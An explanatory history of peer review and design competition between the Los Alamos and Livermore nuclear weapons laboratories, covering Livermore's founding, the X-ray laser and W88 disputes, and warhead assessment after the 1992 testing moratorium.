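# How Los Alamos and Livermore Review Each Other's Nuclear Warheads

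## Why the United States has two warhead design laboratories

Three national laboratories develop and maintain U.S. nuclear warheads. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosive package, the nuclear part of a warhead. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, is responsible for the non-nuclear parts, such as the radar and the arming, fuzing and firing system, and for joining the warhead to the missile or aircraft. Because Los Alamos and Livermore both employ people who could have done the other's work, each can check the other's designs. They did so occasionally during the Cold War and now do so every year.

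The laboratories do not decide what to build. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2020), the Department of Defense operates the missiles and aircraft and sets the military requirements for their warheads, while the Department of Energy oversees research, development and production through its semi-autonomous National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The Congressional Research Service explains elsewhere that Congress authorises the spending each year in the defence authorisation act and provides the money in a separate appropriations act.

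Contractors run the sites day to day. Triad National Security, which consists of Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University, operates Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026). Other companies hold the contracts for Livermore and Sandia. The Department of Energy (2025) put the contractors' workforce at about 65,500 people, most of them at eight sites. A warhead designer therefore works for a contractor, in a federal laboratory, on a requirement that came from the military. According to an article published by Los Alamos (Bartman, 2023), Livermore is responsible for three of the seven weapon systems in the stockpile and Los Alamos for the other four.

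### The founding of Livermore

Los Alamos opened in 1943 and was the country's only design laboratory for nine years. In 1945 it set up a division for engineering and liaison with the military. In 1949 that division became Sandia, a separate corporation managed by the telephone company AT&T.

The argument for a second design laboratory began with the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949. Edward Teller, a physicist who had pressed for a hydrogen bomb since his wartime years at Los Alamos, thought it was the right response. A hydrogen bomb gets its energy mainly from fusing hydrogen and can be far more powerful than the fission bombs of 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, was more cautious. President Truman decided in favour of the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, but Teller doubted that Los Alamos was pursuing it hard enough and lobbied for a competing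 laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the weapons programme, did not want one.

The Air Force supported a second laboratory. It had its own quarrel with Oppenheimer, and according to the blog post *The Second Weapons Lab* (Physics and History, 2020), it withdrew his access to Air Force documents and tried to start a laboratory near Chicago with the University of Illinois. *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), from Livermore's own magazine, *Science & Technology Review*, reports that the Atomic Energy Commission's resistance to a second laboratory weakened when the Air Force gave its support in late 1951.

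Barton Hacker, a historian on Livermore's staff, considered this familiar story, which centres on Teller, partisan and incomplete. In *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, Hacker (1993) gave the larger roles to Ernest Lawrence, who led the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, and to Lawrence's former student Herbert York. In 1950 Lawrence had secured a disused naval air station at Livermore as the site for a giant particle accelerator meant to make nuclear materials. The machine never ran without trouble, and the AEC ended the programme in August 1952. By then, York and a colleague had used the site to prepare instruments for a Los Alamos test in May 1951, the first to ignite a small thermonuclear reaction, and had made their measurements successfully.

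When an AEC commissioner approached Lawrence in December 1951 about a second laboratory, Lawrence could offer a working site and a group of young physicists who had just done well. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, had opposed a second laboratory, but both later testified that this offer helped change their minds. The commissioners took the first formal step toward creating one on 27 May 1952. Livermore opened on 2 September with a budget of $600,000 and 123 employees, about fifty of whom were still in Berkeley.

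Congress ordered a study of how the laboratories check each other from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The resulting report, *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), describes Livermore as chartered to work on designs deliberately different from those of Los Alamos. It gives two reasons besides the hydrogen bomb: people do better work when equally skilled peers challenge them, and a second group of designers lowers the risk of groupthink and blind spots.

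Hacker found more modest aims in the planning papers. York expected the new laboratory mainly to support Los Alamos with diagnostic experiments and, in the longer run, to contribute some new ideas. Neither the AEC nor the University of California, which ran both laboratories for the AEC, wrote down a precise mission. Hacker's account deserves more weight on the founders' intentions because he worked from letters and notes of the time, while the committee wrote sixty years later in a report that strongly endorsed design competition. The two laboratories were rivals within a few years, but the rivalry seems to have developed under pressure from Teller and the Air Force rather than from a plan made in 1952.

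### Failures, then Polaris

Livermore's first designers were novices who looked for ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. Their first device, Ruth, exploded so weakly on 31 March 1953 that more than half of its 300-foot steel tower was left standing. The second, Ray, failed eleven days later. An anniversary history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory repeats the legend that the team had put Ray on a much shorter tower to make sure that none of the tower would be left. Scientists at Los Alamos were gleeful about both failures, Bartman writes. In 1954 Livermore's first thermonuclear test, Koon, produced about a tenth of the expected yield.

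The National Academies committee cited the early failures as evidence that Livermore was taking a fresh look at weapon design, but they are weak evidence, since inexperienced people fail with ordinary ideas too. The successes of 1955 and 1956 are better evidence, because they came in a field that Los Alamos had left fairly open. Los Alamos was busy with the large hydrogen bombs that the Air Force wanted, while Livermore worked on small weapons and found customers in the Navy and in the Army, which wanted nuclear artillery shells.

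Livermore made its reputation through work for the Navy. In the summer of 1956, the Navy sponsored a study of antisubmarine warfare at Nobska Point in Massachusetts. It then planned to put four 80-ton missiles on a submarine by 1965, because existing hydrogen warheads needed missiles of that size. Teller asked the meeting, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" He promised a one-megaton warhead, small enough for a much lighter missile, within five years. He recalled that everyone else there, including the Los Alamos representatives, said nobody could do it in the near future, and that his own staff were horrified when he told them.

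In June 1957 the Navy assigned Livermore the design of the warhead for its new missile, Polaris. The Navy accepted the first sixteen warheads in July 1960, and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol that November. On 6 May 1962 another submarine fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead, which exploded over the ocean about a thousand miles away. According to Science & Technology Review, no other US nuclear missile has gone through a full test from launch to detonation. By the end of the 1960s most of the warheads in the country's strategic stockpile were Livermore designs.

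Polaris is the best single argument for having two laboratories. Los Alamos designers thought its warhead was not yet possible, while the newer laboratory at Livermore thought it was, and Livermore was right. Much of this account comes from Teller and Livermore's own publications, so some caution is needed about who said what at Nobska. But Bartman, writing for Los Alamos, also grants that Teller's boldness proved justified.

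### Competition, peer review and test

Livermore won its place as the second design laboratory by offering a design that Los Alamos would not, and nuclear tests then showed that its designs worked. Neither the competing proposal nor the tests were peer review, though people often speak of all three as one kind of check.

In a design competition, two laboratories work on the same requirement and a customer chooses one design. The National Academies committee said that this "is not a type of peer review". It distinguished a design study, in which the teams produce only analyses and computer simulations, from a full competition, in which the winning team goes on to build a prototype. The aim of both is to find the design that best meets a set of goals. The chosen design may still have a flaw that neither team has noticed.

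Peer review, as the committee defines it, is review by experts who are independent of the work but could have done it themselves. A university physicist may ask excellent questions about a warhead and still not be a peer, because he could not have designed one. In the United States, the people qualified to be peers for work on the nuclear explosive package are at Los Alamos or Livermore. A review by staff of the same laboratory who did not do the work is called in-house review, and a review by qualified experts from the other laboratory is called interlaboratory peer review. In both cases the reviewers look for flaws in a single design, and there need not be an alternative to compare it with.

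In a nuclear test, designers predict how a device will behave, explode it and compare the result with their prediction. The committee called testing "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'", although no peer is involved. The result is very hard to dispute, but most tests involved only the nuclear explosive package, not the complete warhead. Designers could also get a good result without understanding it. In Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* (2005), Bruce Goodwin, who designed weapons at Los Alamos and later headed the weapons programme at Livermore, said that in the testing years most people were happy so long as the device went off.

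Before the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories relied mainly on competition and testing and made little use of peer review. The National Academies committee counted more than 50 formal design competitions between the two laboratories during the Cold War. Los Alamos worked with Sandia's designers in Albuquerque, Livermore worked with the Sandia branch that opened next to it in 1956, and each pair competed for the right to design the next weapon. The pairs were not wholly independent, because both relied on the same Sandia groups in Albuquerque for certain components, including the radar. The team that originated the winning design usually also developed it in detail, but the government occasionally gave that job to the other team to even out the workload.

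Each laboratory reviewed its own calculations and designs before a device went to the test site. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. The committee thought many of them were closer to experiments, since the designers were trying out new concepts and a number of these did not behave as expected. When a test fell short, all three laboratories saw the results and tried to find the flaw. Interlaboratory review was most likely to happen then. Otherwise it was infrequent and informal, although in one famous case Los Alamos showed that a Livermore concept for an X-ray laser was not feasible.

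The committee and Bartman both say review was scarce because a laboratory that could test its design had less need of a rival's opinion. Testing had stopped once before, during a moratorium that the United States observed from November 1958 to September 1961. The country deployed the first Polaris warheads in that period, with changes from the designs that Livermore had tested. The designers trusted them largely because of computer models.

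### Why the two laboratories designed differently

The two laboratories produced different weapons even though they had the same owner, the same manager and essentially the same mission. Sybil Francis's *Warhead politics* (1995), a doctoral thesis in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the fullest attempt to explain why. It examines how the two-laboratory system arose, how it functioned and how it affected the weapons.

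*Warhead politics* explains what the laboratories did more by incentives than by personalities. It names four influences: the military's demand for nuclear weapons, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, support in Congress for competition, and Livermore's position as the "second lab". The history of the 1950s shows how these could work together. The armed services wanted many kinds of weapon, so there was room for more than one approach. A second laboratory that copied the first would have been hard to justify to its funders. To survive, Livermore therefore had to take on work that Los Alamos thought too risky or not worth the trouble.

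Both laboratories benefited from this division of work. Livermore gained its own customers, first the Army and the Navy and then, during the 1960s, the Air Force, which increasingly gave it the warheads for intercontinental missiles. Los Alamos kept most of the Air Force's bombs and could continue refining the designs it knew. The division was never permanent, and in the 1970s the government chose Los Alamos to design the warhead for the Trident submarine missile, although Livermore had made its reputation in that field.

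Francis later said that competition between the laboratories did as much as competition with the Soviet Union to drive innovation in the arms race, and perhaps more (Markoff, 2011, *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*, New York Times). She described Livermore as entrepreneurial and ready to take risks, and Los Alamos as more formal and bureaucratic.

Nobody can check the comparison with the Soviet Union, because there was no Cold War in which the United States had only one laboratory. The National Academies committee supports the narrower claim that competition made warheads smaller and lighter and so made new missiles possible. Livermore also issued the thesis as a laboratory report, and most published histories of the rivalry come from one of the two laboratories.

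It is easier to believe that the two laboratories' approaches differed deeply. Goodwin moved from Los Alamos to Livermore in 1985 after taking part in two nuclear tests, and he told Slate that he then "learned how to do everything all over again." Weapons designers stereotyped Livermore's designs as elegant but complex and Los Alamos's as crude but effective, a description both laboratories rejected.

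### The costs of rivalry

There was resentment between the laboratories from the start. In 1952 the press wrongly credited Livermore with the first successful hydrogen bomb test, which was the work of Los Alamos. Two years later Teller testified against Oppenheimer at the hearing over his security clearance, and many at Los Alamos never forgave him. When Teller, in poor health, came to Los Alamos for its fiftieth anniversary in 1993, employees snubbed him. In the late 1980s a Livermore scientist joked to Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied the weapons laboratories, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy."

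According to an article in the Washington Monthly, people at Los Alamos saw Livermore as radical and potentially dangerous, while people at Livermore saw Los Alamos as stodgy. Los Alamos tested its hydrogen bomb in 1952, the year Livermore opened with 123 people, and Livermore did not test anything until the following spring. These dates don't fit well with a view among historians, reported in the same article, that the rancour was probably worth it because competition gave the United States the bomb sooner. At most, the prospect of a second laboratory may have hurried Los Alamos along. Polaris is a much better example of what competition achieved.

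Having two laboratories is also expensive. Mark Herrmann, who directs weapons physics and design at Livermore, told Bartman that during the Cold War both laboratories developed expertise on every front they needed. The informal rule against duplication applied to designs, so the country still paid for two sets of designers and equipment. The Washington Monthly reports that some members of a government task force privately favoured a merger, which would have saved money on security and staff. While the laboratories were producing new warheads, supporters could cite them to justify the expense. Without new warheads, the case for a second laboratory depends much more on how well it finds the first one's mistakes.

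A rival laboratory is probably good at finding flaws in a design. Colleagues in one laboratory have usually learned the trade from the same people and may share the same assumptions. They may also have to work closely with the designer afterwards. Gusterson told the Washington Monthly that when he wanted to know what was wrong with a large facility at Livermore, he asked people at Los Alamos, and vice versa. Teller said of a dispute in the 1970s that the laboratories needed each other "to keep each other honest".

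A reviewer from the other laboratory belongs to an institution that may want the next assignment for itself, and may have been taught for years that the rival laboratory's designs are crude or reckless. While the test site was open, a nuclear test could settle an unfair criticism. The cases that follow are about criticisms that could no longer be settled this way, including what a rival can see in a design that the designer's own colleagues miss, and what problems a rival might see that are not there.

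## The X-ray laser and the W88: two disputes of the late Cold War

In the 1980s, scientists at each laboratory criticised a major project of the other. Physicists at Los Alamos doubted that Livermore's X-ray laser worked as well as Livermore reported, and others doubted it too, some of them earlier. According to one magazine, Livermore scientists judged a new Los Alamos warhead, the W88, to be unsafe. The United States gave up the laser and kept the warhead, but it is hard to say whether the W88's critics were mistaken.

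### Livermore's claims for the X-ray laser

In 1975 George Chapline and Lowell Wood of Livermore calculated that an X-ray laser would need an extremely short and powerful burst of energy to start it, according to Optics & Photonics News. At that time people expected to use such lasers mainly in materials science and basic research. Chapline later saw that a nuclear explosion could supply the energy. The explosion would energise a set of thin rods, and each rod would send out a beam of X-rays just before the explosion destroyed it. In November 1980 Livermore tested this underground in Nevada and concluded that it had worked.

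In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a defence against nuclear missiles, and his administration set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars. The X-ray laser appealed to supporters of missile defence because a single bomb might power many beams and destroy many missiles. The device would have to work in space, since X-rays do not travel far through air. Military planners also had to consider that the Soviet Union might build one and use it against American satellites.

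Officials in Washington heard about the laser from two groups at Livermore. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, reported through the laboratory's official channels. Edward Teller and his protégé Wood wrote to and briefed senior officials independently. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), an investigation by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), records much of what both groups told officials.

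### Woodruff against Teller and Wood

On 22 December 1983, six days after a test that seemed to show the laser working, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. He said that three measurements from a test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff thought both statements premature. Within a week he drafted a letter in which he changed "quantitative" to "qualitative" and said that Livermore still had to do critical physics experiments before it could judge whether a weapon was possible.

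Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist (he had led the physics division at Los Alamos) who knew Teller was a "technical optimist" and would not misunderstand him. Teller explained that, as a theorist, he thought the basic question was whether anyone could make an X-ray laser at all, and that once a test had answered it, only engineering remained.

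By late 1984 Livermore had moved from its original concept, Excalibur, to a far brighter one, Super-Excalibur, which existed mainly as theory. The laboratory had begun experiments on components but had not carried out a nuclear test of the concept. On 28 December Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, that a single module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, a much larger claim than he had made a year earlier.

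Woodruff drafted another correction, calling a weapon close to that description "Not impossible, but very unlikely". He added that at its current funding Livermore could not reach even the original Excalibur's brightness before the end of the century. Batzel again preferred that he not send the letter, this time because it asked Nitze for money and such requests were supposed to go through the Department of Energy. Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours in February 1985 but left him nothing in writing.

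In April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, and Woodruff could not arrange a meeting with Casey to give his own view. Woodruff resigned as associate director that October. In a statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab*, Batzel denied that the resignation had anything to do with a critical article about the laser in the journal Science. In April 1987 Woodruff filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, alleging that Batzel had retaliated against him. He later moved to Los Alamos.

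### The General Accounting Office's findings

After the grievance became public, Congressman George Brown of California asked GAO to investigate. The auditors compared the statements Woodruff objected to with what he and others had told the same officials through Livermore's official channel, and found that most were similar.

In January 1984, about two weeks after drafting his first correction, Woodruff sent Keyworth a memorandum that described two of Teller's three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". He called the third qualitative and said more experiments were needed before anyone could judge the weapon. Soon after Teller's letters of December 1984, Woodruff began to include Super-Excalibur's brightness goal in his own presentations, including one to a group of senators. In February 1985 he wrote that it was "much too early to sell this as anything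 more than a concept", but only in a version of a letter that stayed inside Livermore. The version for the Department of Energy was milder.

GAO also asked Livermore scientists who knew the programme whether the disputed statements were accurate, and found no general agreement. Most of those who offered an opinion on the timing of Super-Excalibur thought success within a few years was conceivable, or at least not impossible, especially with considerable support.

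These findings weaken Woodruff's complaint that Teller and Wood were saying things the laboratory would not, but they are much less useful for judging whether those things were true. GAO used the information from Livermore's official channel as its standard without checking it, and did not try to decide whether either side was correct. This method would miss any case where the whole laboratory was too optimistic, and there was at least one. Wood had taken some of his figures for the CIA from test results that Livermore later found to be incorrect and modified in the summer of 1985. The programme's leader told GAO that Livermore had believed those figures at the time.

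Woodruff's successor, George Miller, clearly agreed with him on one point, telling GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and was still not ready.

The Department of Energy had already held its own inquiry in 1987, conducted by George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. They found Teller and Wood optimistic but accepted that the two had spoken as individuals. The officials who had received the claims told Foster that they did not feel misled. Dacey thought Batzel had acted within his authority, though he granted that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing.

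Representative Pete Stark called on GAO to retract its report, but in 1989 the agency refused. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), GAO stood by its conclusion that Teller's letters were not unwarranted when he wrote them. That conclusion concerns what Teller could reasonably have believed, and it depends heavily on how good the test results were.

### Who found the faults in the measurements

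Livermore judged the laser's power with an instrument that had to work beside a nuclear explosion. According to later histories of the programme, the explosion heated parts of the instrument, which then gave off their own signal, and Livermore had not calibrated the instrument to separate that signal from the laser's. A strong reading could therefore have come from the heated parts rather than from a strong laser.

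George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, seems to have been the first to point this out, in a memo he circulated soon after the December 1983 test. In August 1984 Los Alamos physicists put an X-ray laser into one of their own underground tests, measured the output by different methods and found little or no sign of laser action. Paul Robinson of Los Alamos wrote to Miller that he doubted whether anyone had demonstrated the laser at all, and that Livermore's managers were losing credibility because they would not stand up to Teller and Wood.

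Livermore's next major test, in March 1985, again looked like a great success. Los Alamos physicists reviewed the results, noticed the same problem that Maenchen had, and confirmed it by adding the missing calibration to another test. In June 1985 an internal Livermore review by Joseph Nilsen also concluded that the system was not working. In September the JASON group, scientists who advise the government on defence, reached the same conclusion.

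GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), an earlier and shorter report, is more favorable to Livermore. In it, GAO credited the laboratory's own scientists with raising the doubts about accuracy and reported that Livermore had briefed SDI officials in June 1985 and again in July with corrected data. According to the Department of Energy, Livermore had itself requested most of the scientific reviews to get independent peer review.

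GAO interviewed everyone the Los Angeles Times had named as a critic. All were participants in the programme or peer reviewers, and they generally supported it. None denied that the laser had worked to some degree. Robinson's letter went further. GAO also rejected the newspaper's claim of a "design flaw" in the instrument, the most contested point, but said it could not give its reasons in an unclassified document, so outsiders could not check them.

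The dispute became public just before the next test, which was to cost $30 million. In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shadow Over ‘Star Wars’* called for a delay until Livermore had a reliable instrument, a wait it estimated at six months to a year. Members of Congress also asked for a delay, and the Pentagon replied that there was no reason to postpone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*. GAO also saw no need for a delay, since Livermore had by then changed some of its equipment. The test went ahead in December. Later histories report that the new instrument showed at most a tenth of the output that theory required.

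Livermore ended its work on the laser as a weapon in 1988. In July 1992 the Department of Energy cancelled the last scheduled test, under a new policy that allowed tests only for weapon safety and reliability, the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Star Wars’ Test Is Quietly Canceled* (1992).

### What the rival laboratory added

Los Alamos showed that Livermore's measurements were unreliable, which is a good reason to doubt Livermore's claims but does not prove that nobody could ever build an X-ray laser. The National Academies committee therefore oversimplifies when it credits Los Alamos with showing that the concept was infeasible.

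In 1987, after an 18-month study of the lasers and particle beams proposed for missile defence, a panel of the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, estimated that researchers would need at least another decade to learn whether such weapons were feasible. According to The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, the only technical challenge to the panel came from Wood at Livermore and Gregory Canavan at Los Alamos, so opinion did not split simply by laboratory. In May 1984, three months before Los Alamos's own test cast doubt on the laser, Los Alamos staff had helped Livermore and Sandia write a programme plan with an optimistic date for Excalibur.

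Maenchen's memo and Nilsen's report count in favour of in-house review, because they show that Livermore had people who could see the fault and were willing to say so. The critics at Los Alamos had the advantage of being able to make an independent measurement with separate equipment, while Maenchen could only argue from Livermore's data. They also did not work for Batzel, who could discourage a letter from Woodruff but not one from Robinson.

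But independence did not bring quick results. Robinson sent his letter to Livermore, the laboratory he was criticising, and Livermore did not brief SDI officials on corrected data until the summer of 1985, about a year after Los Alamos's test. The argument might still have stayed among people with security clearances if newspapers had not taken it up. Energy Secretary John Herrington would have preferred to keep it private. A reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times' *'A Gag on Science'* quotes him as saying that the dispute "needs to be fought out inside the lab". Woodruff had already tried to do that, with little success.

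### Objections to the W88

Los Alamos designed the W88 warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile in a competition with Livermore that put great weight on small size. The Washington Monthly reports that at the end of the Cold War Livermore scientists reviewed the design, concluded that it was unsafe and advised against building it. It says that they were wrong and that Los Alamos was insulted by their judgement. The magazine names no source for this account. Public official documents from the period confirm that people were worried about the W88, but do not trace the worry to a formal Livermore review.

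The safety concerns became public in May 1990, when the directors of all three laboratories testified to the Senate. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) repeats a Washington Post report that Department of Energy investigators, not Livermore, had studied the possible effects of a fire in the missile's propellant. They found that the W88 could scatter radioactive material or even detonate. An accident while crews were loading missiles at the submarine bases in Washington State and Georgia could have devastated nearby towns. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney answered that the W88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed" and met all current safety standards.

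The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile asked a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell to review nuclear weapons safety in general. The panel's report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), is the best public source on the W88. The panel listed several features that raised safety questions, and Los Alamos was not responsible for all of them.

One issue was the chemical explosive that sets off the nuclear reaction. The W88 uses a conventional high explosive, which is likely to detonate in a violent accident, such as an aircraft fire or crash, and scatter plutonium. An insensitive explosive is much harder to set off by accident, but it holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead has to be larger and heavier. That was a serious drawback because the Navy wanted a small warhead.

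The other features concerned the missile. The warheads sit close to its third-stage motor, which burns a powerful propellant that can detonate. A Livermore physicist might reasonably complain about any of this, but Los Alamos could not have changed the propellant.

The panel also considered the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. It reported that computers had only recently become powerful enough to model such accidents in three dimensions, and that the new calculations showed the older two-dimensional ones to be inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads, the risk was greater than the laboratories had believed. The panel discussed individual warheads in a classified volume, so it is unclear from the public version whether the W88 was one of them.

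Production of the W88 had stopped because the plant that made its plutonium parts had shut down. The panel asked whether the country should resume production as planned or use the pause to redesign the missile, and it left the answer to a government-wide review. It did not call the W88 unsafe or advise against building it.

Cheney and the critics may both have been right. If the chemical explosive went off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT could be no more than one in a million. There was no numerical standard for the scattering of plutonium, so a warhead could meet every numerical limit and still scatter plutonium over a harbour town if its explosive went off in a fire.

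At least one Livermore physicist, Ray Kidder, did examine the matter in writing. His *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (1991), prepared for Congress, compared the safety of American warheads, including those on the Trident missiles. Kidder estimated that adding modern safety features to the warheads of three missiles, including the Trident II, would take 10 to 20 nuclear tests. Senators then asked him how many tests the country could avoid if the Navy did without the insensitive explosive. That exchange was about how many tests a safer warhead would require, and it does not match the verdict that the magazine describes.

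The magazine's phrase "wrongly as it turned out" probably means that the country kept the W88 and nothing bad happened. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, from the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, reports that by the mid-1990s the government was planning no warhead replacements for safety. But a good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents. If the W88 had a one in a thousand chance of a serious accident each year, an unacceptable risk, it would still have about a 97 per cent chance of going thirty years without one.

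### How officials could have judged the two alarms

Both laboratories stood to gain, so officials could not have learned much by asking who would benefit. Livermore had competed for the W88. Los Alamos had its own missile-defence work and drew on the same SDI money. GAO found that $20 million of the $38 million SDI gave the laboratories in fiscal year 1986 went to Livermore for the X-ray laser. Los Alamos and Sandia shared the rest, mostly for other projects.

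It would have been more useful to ask whether anyone at the criticised laboratory agreed with the critics. By 1984 at least one person at Livermore agreed with the critics of the X-ray laser, and by the summer of 1985 an internal review there had confirmed this. An official who knew of Maenchen's memo and the Los Alamos test had two independent reasons to discount Teller's letter to Nitze. There is no record of similar internal agreement with the critics of the W88.

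The judgement was easier for a third weapon, a short-range missile that American bombers carried on alert, because everyone agreed. At the hearing in May 1990, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all wanted to reduce the risk it posed, and the Air Force soon took it off alert. The Drell panel noted, however, that people had been raising concerns about the missile since 1974.

Officials could also have asked what would settle each dispute. For the laser, it was another test with a better instrument. If the Pentagon had insisted on that instrument in 1984, the country would have learned a year sooner how weak the beam was. No single test could settle the dispute over the W88. Everyone agreed that the warhead lacked the safer explosive, and the argument was about how often fires and dropped missiles happen and how much performance the Navy should give up to guard against them.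 Weapons scientists could estimate the risk, but the government had to decide whether to accept it.

The panel proposed that in any dispute the designers should have to prove that a weapon is safe, and that a lack of evidence that it is unsafe should not be enough. Under that rule, Los Alamos and the Navy would have had to answer a Livermore warning about the W88, even one without proof. The same rule would have required Livermore to show that the X-ray laser's signal came from the beam before anyone told the White House that it did. The drawback is that a rival could delay a good design by raising doubts, and the designers would have to do most of the work of resolving them.

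To make the rule workable, the panel wanted a standing team of critics for every weapon. Each laboratory would chair the reviews of the other's designs, and nobody who had worked on the weapon could take part. The panel called these groups Red Teams, a name that the laboratories now use for a somewhat different body. If a team and the designers could not agree on a safety issue, the team could appeal to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which the Defense and Energy Departments run jointly, and if necessary to the two Secretaries. Woodruff had no such right in 1983. A team of this kind would have presented Livermore's objections to the W88, whatever they were, as a formal case that Los Alamos had to answer.

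## The W76 review after nuclear testing stopped

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Nelson recounts in *If it Ain't Broke* that later that year President George H. W. Bush halted design work on new warheads and signed the law that began the testing moratorium. The first warhead that the laboratories reviewed intensively under the moratorium was the W76, which Los Alamos had designed for the Navy's Trident submarine missiles. In the mid-1990s Livermore and a Los Alamos team separately assessed it in depth. The W76 therefore comes closer than the X-ray laser or the W88 to a direct comparison between in-house review and review by a rival.

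### What the moratorium removed

Engineers can test many parts of a warhead separately, but not the nuclear explosive package. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) explains that the package's parts interact very quickly and at extreme temperatures, so some of what happens inside it occurs only in a nuclear explosion.

Congress set up a panel to judge whether the country could stay confident in its warheads without nuclear tests. Its chairman was John Foster, the former Livermore director who had looked into the X-ray laser dispute, and its members included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. In *FY 1999 Report*, Agnew, Foster and colleagues (1999) wrote that designers had used nuclear tests to check major design decisions, confirm problems that inspectors had found and prove that repairs worked. Some results surprised the designers. A test of the W80, a Los Alamos warhead for cruise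 missiles, revealed a problem in cold conditions less than a year after production began, according to Hafemeister in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough for a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*.

Nuclear testing had never shown how often a warhead would fail, because the laboratories tested each type too few times. A warhead that worked only nine times in ten would still have about a one-in-three chance of passing ten tests in a row. The laboratories also usually maintained warheads in service without nuclear tests. Hafemeister cites Department of Energy records that list only four changes to existing warheads since 1970 that required an underground test. After 1992, the laboratories could no longer hold a test when they found a serious problem or could not agree about one.

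By 1999 the laboratories had changed the design of some weapons in the stockpile. Agnew and colleagues reported that the laboratories would have confirmed those changes with nuclear tests if not for the moratorium. Instead, experts reviewed the changes and judged the risk acceptable, so the decisions depended on how good the reviewers were.

### Old data, new experiments and simulation

In 1993 the Department of Energy, on instructions from the President and Congress, set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the warheads without testing. It relies heavily on the record of about a thousand past tests, which has gaps. Designers mostly wanted broad results, such as the amount of energy released, and GAO found that they set up only a few tests to measure the uncertainty in a particular part of the package. The record also becomes less useful with time, because nobody ever tested a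 warhead that was many decades old and each repair makes a warhead slightly more different from the tested version.

To fill the gaps, the laboratories run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Scientists at Los Alamos measure how warhead materials behave under shocks from chemical explosives. Livermore built the National Ignition Facility, a very large laser, to produce temperatures and pressures that approach those in an exploding weapon. Scientists still have to extrapolate because the laser does not fully reach those conditions.

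Computer simulation connects the experiments with the old tests. Each laboratory has its own codes and adjusts them to fit past results. The codes contain tens of thousands of equations and numbers. According to Agnew and colleagues, some came from dependable experiments, some from detailed theory and some from "a rough guess", so a good simulation requires an analyst who knows which is which.

The two laboratories' codes differ in important ways, including how they describe the behaviour of plutonium under pressure. The National Academies committee reported that both laboratories tend to trust a result when teams with different assumptions and methods get similar answers, and that they work to find out why when the answers differ. This is sensible, but both laboratories fit their codes to American test data, so they could agree because they share that evidence, even if both are wrong. Their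 agreement is more convincing when both have predicted a result that neither had already fitted.

By 2015, each of the three laboratories was taking part in about 800 reviews of nuclear weapons work a year. About half involved only a laboratory's own staff. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly a quarter included people from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and another quarter included outsiders such as academics or military customers. After 1992, the review processes became more formal, and the two design laboratories relied on each other much more. Agnew and colleagues saw review as a way to challenge designers' assumptions now that designers no longer faced the risk of a failed test.

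### Margin and uncertainty

Reviewers who cannot ask for a nuclear test need another way to express how concerned they are. In 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore began to develop a common method, which they called the quantification of margins and uncertainties, and in 2003 the heads of their weapons programmes published a paper on it. Eardley (2005), writing for the JASON group of government advisers, described the method as a way of dealing with the reliability of a complex system and with how much an estimate of that reliability can be trusted.

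Experts begin by listing everything that must go right for the weapon to work. For each item, they decide what counts as acceptable performance and as failure. The margin, M, is the distance between the expected performance and the point of failure. The uncertainty, U, is how wrong that estimate could be. The laboratories call M divided by U a confidence ratio.

Suppose a pump must deliver a pressure of at least 70 units and engineers expect it to deliver 100. The margin is 30. One team thinks the estimate could be wrong by 10, so its ratio of margin to uncertainty is 30/10, or 3. A second team accepts both the 70 and the 100 but thinks the estimate could be wrong by 25, so its ratio is 30/25, or 1.2. The pump would still work in either team's worst case, but it would deliver 90 units in the first team's and only 75 in the second's.

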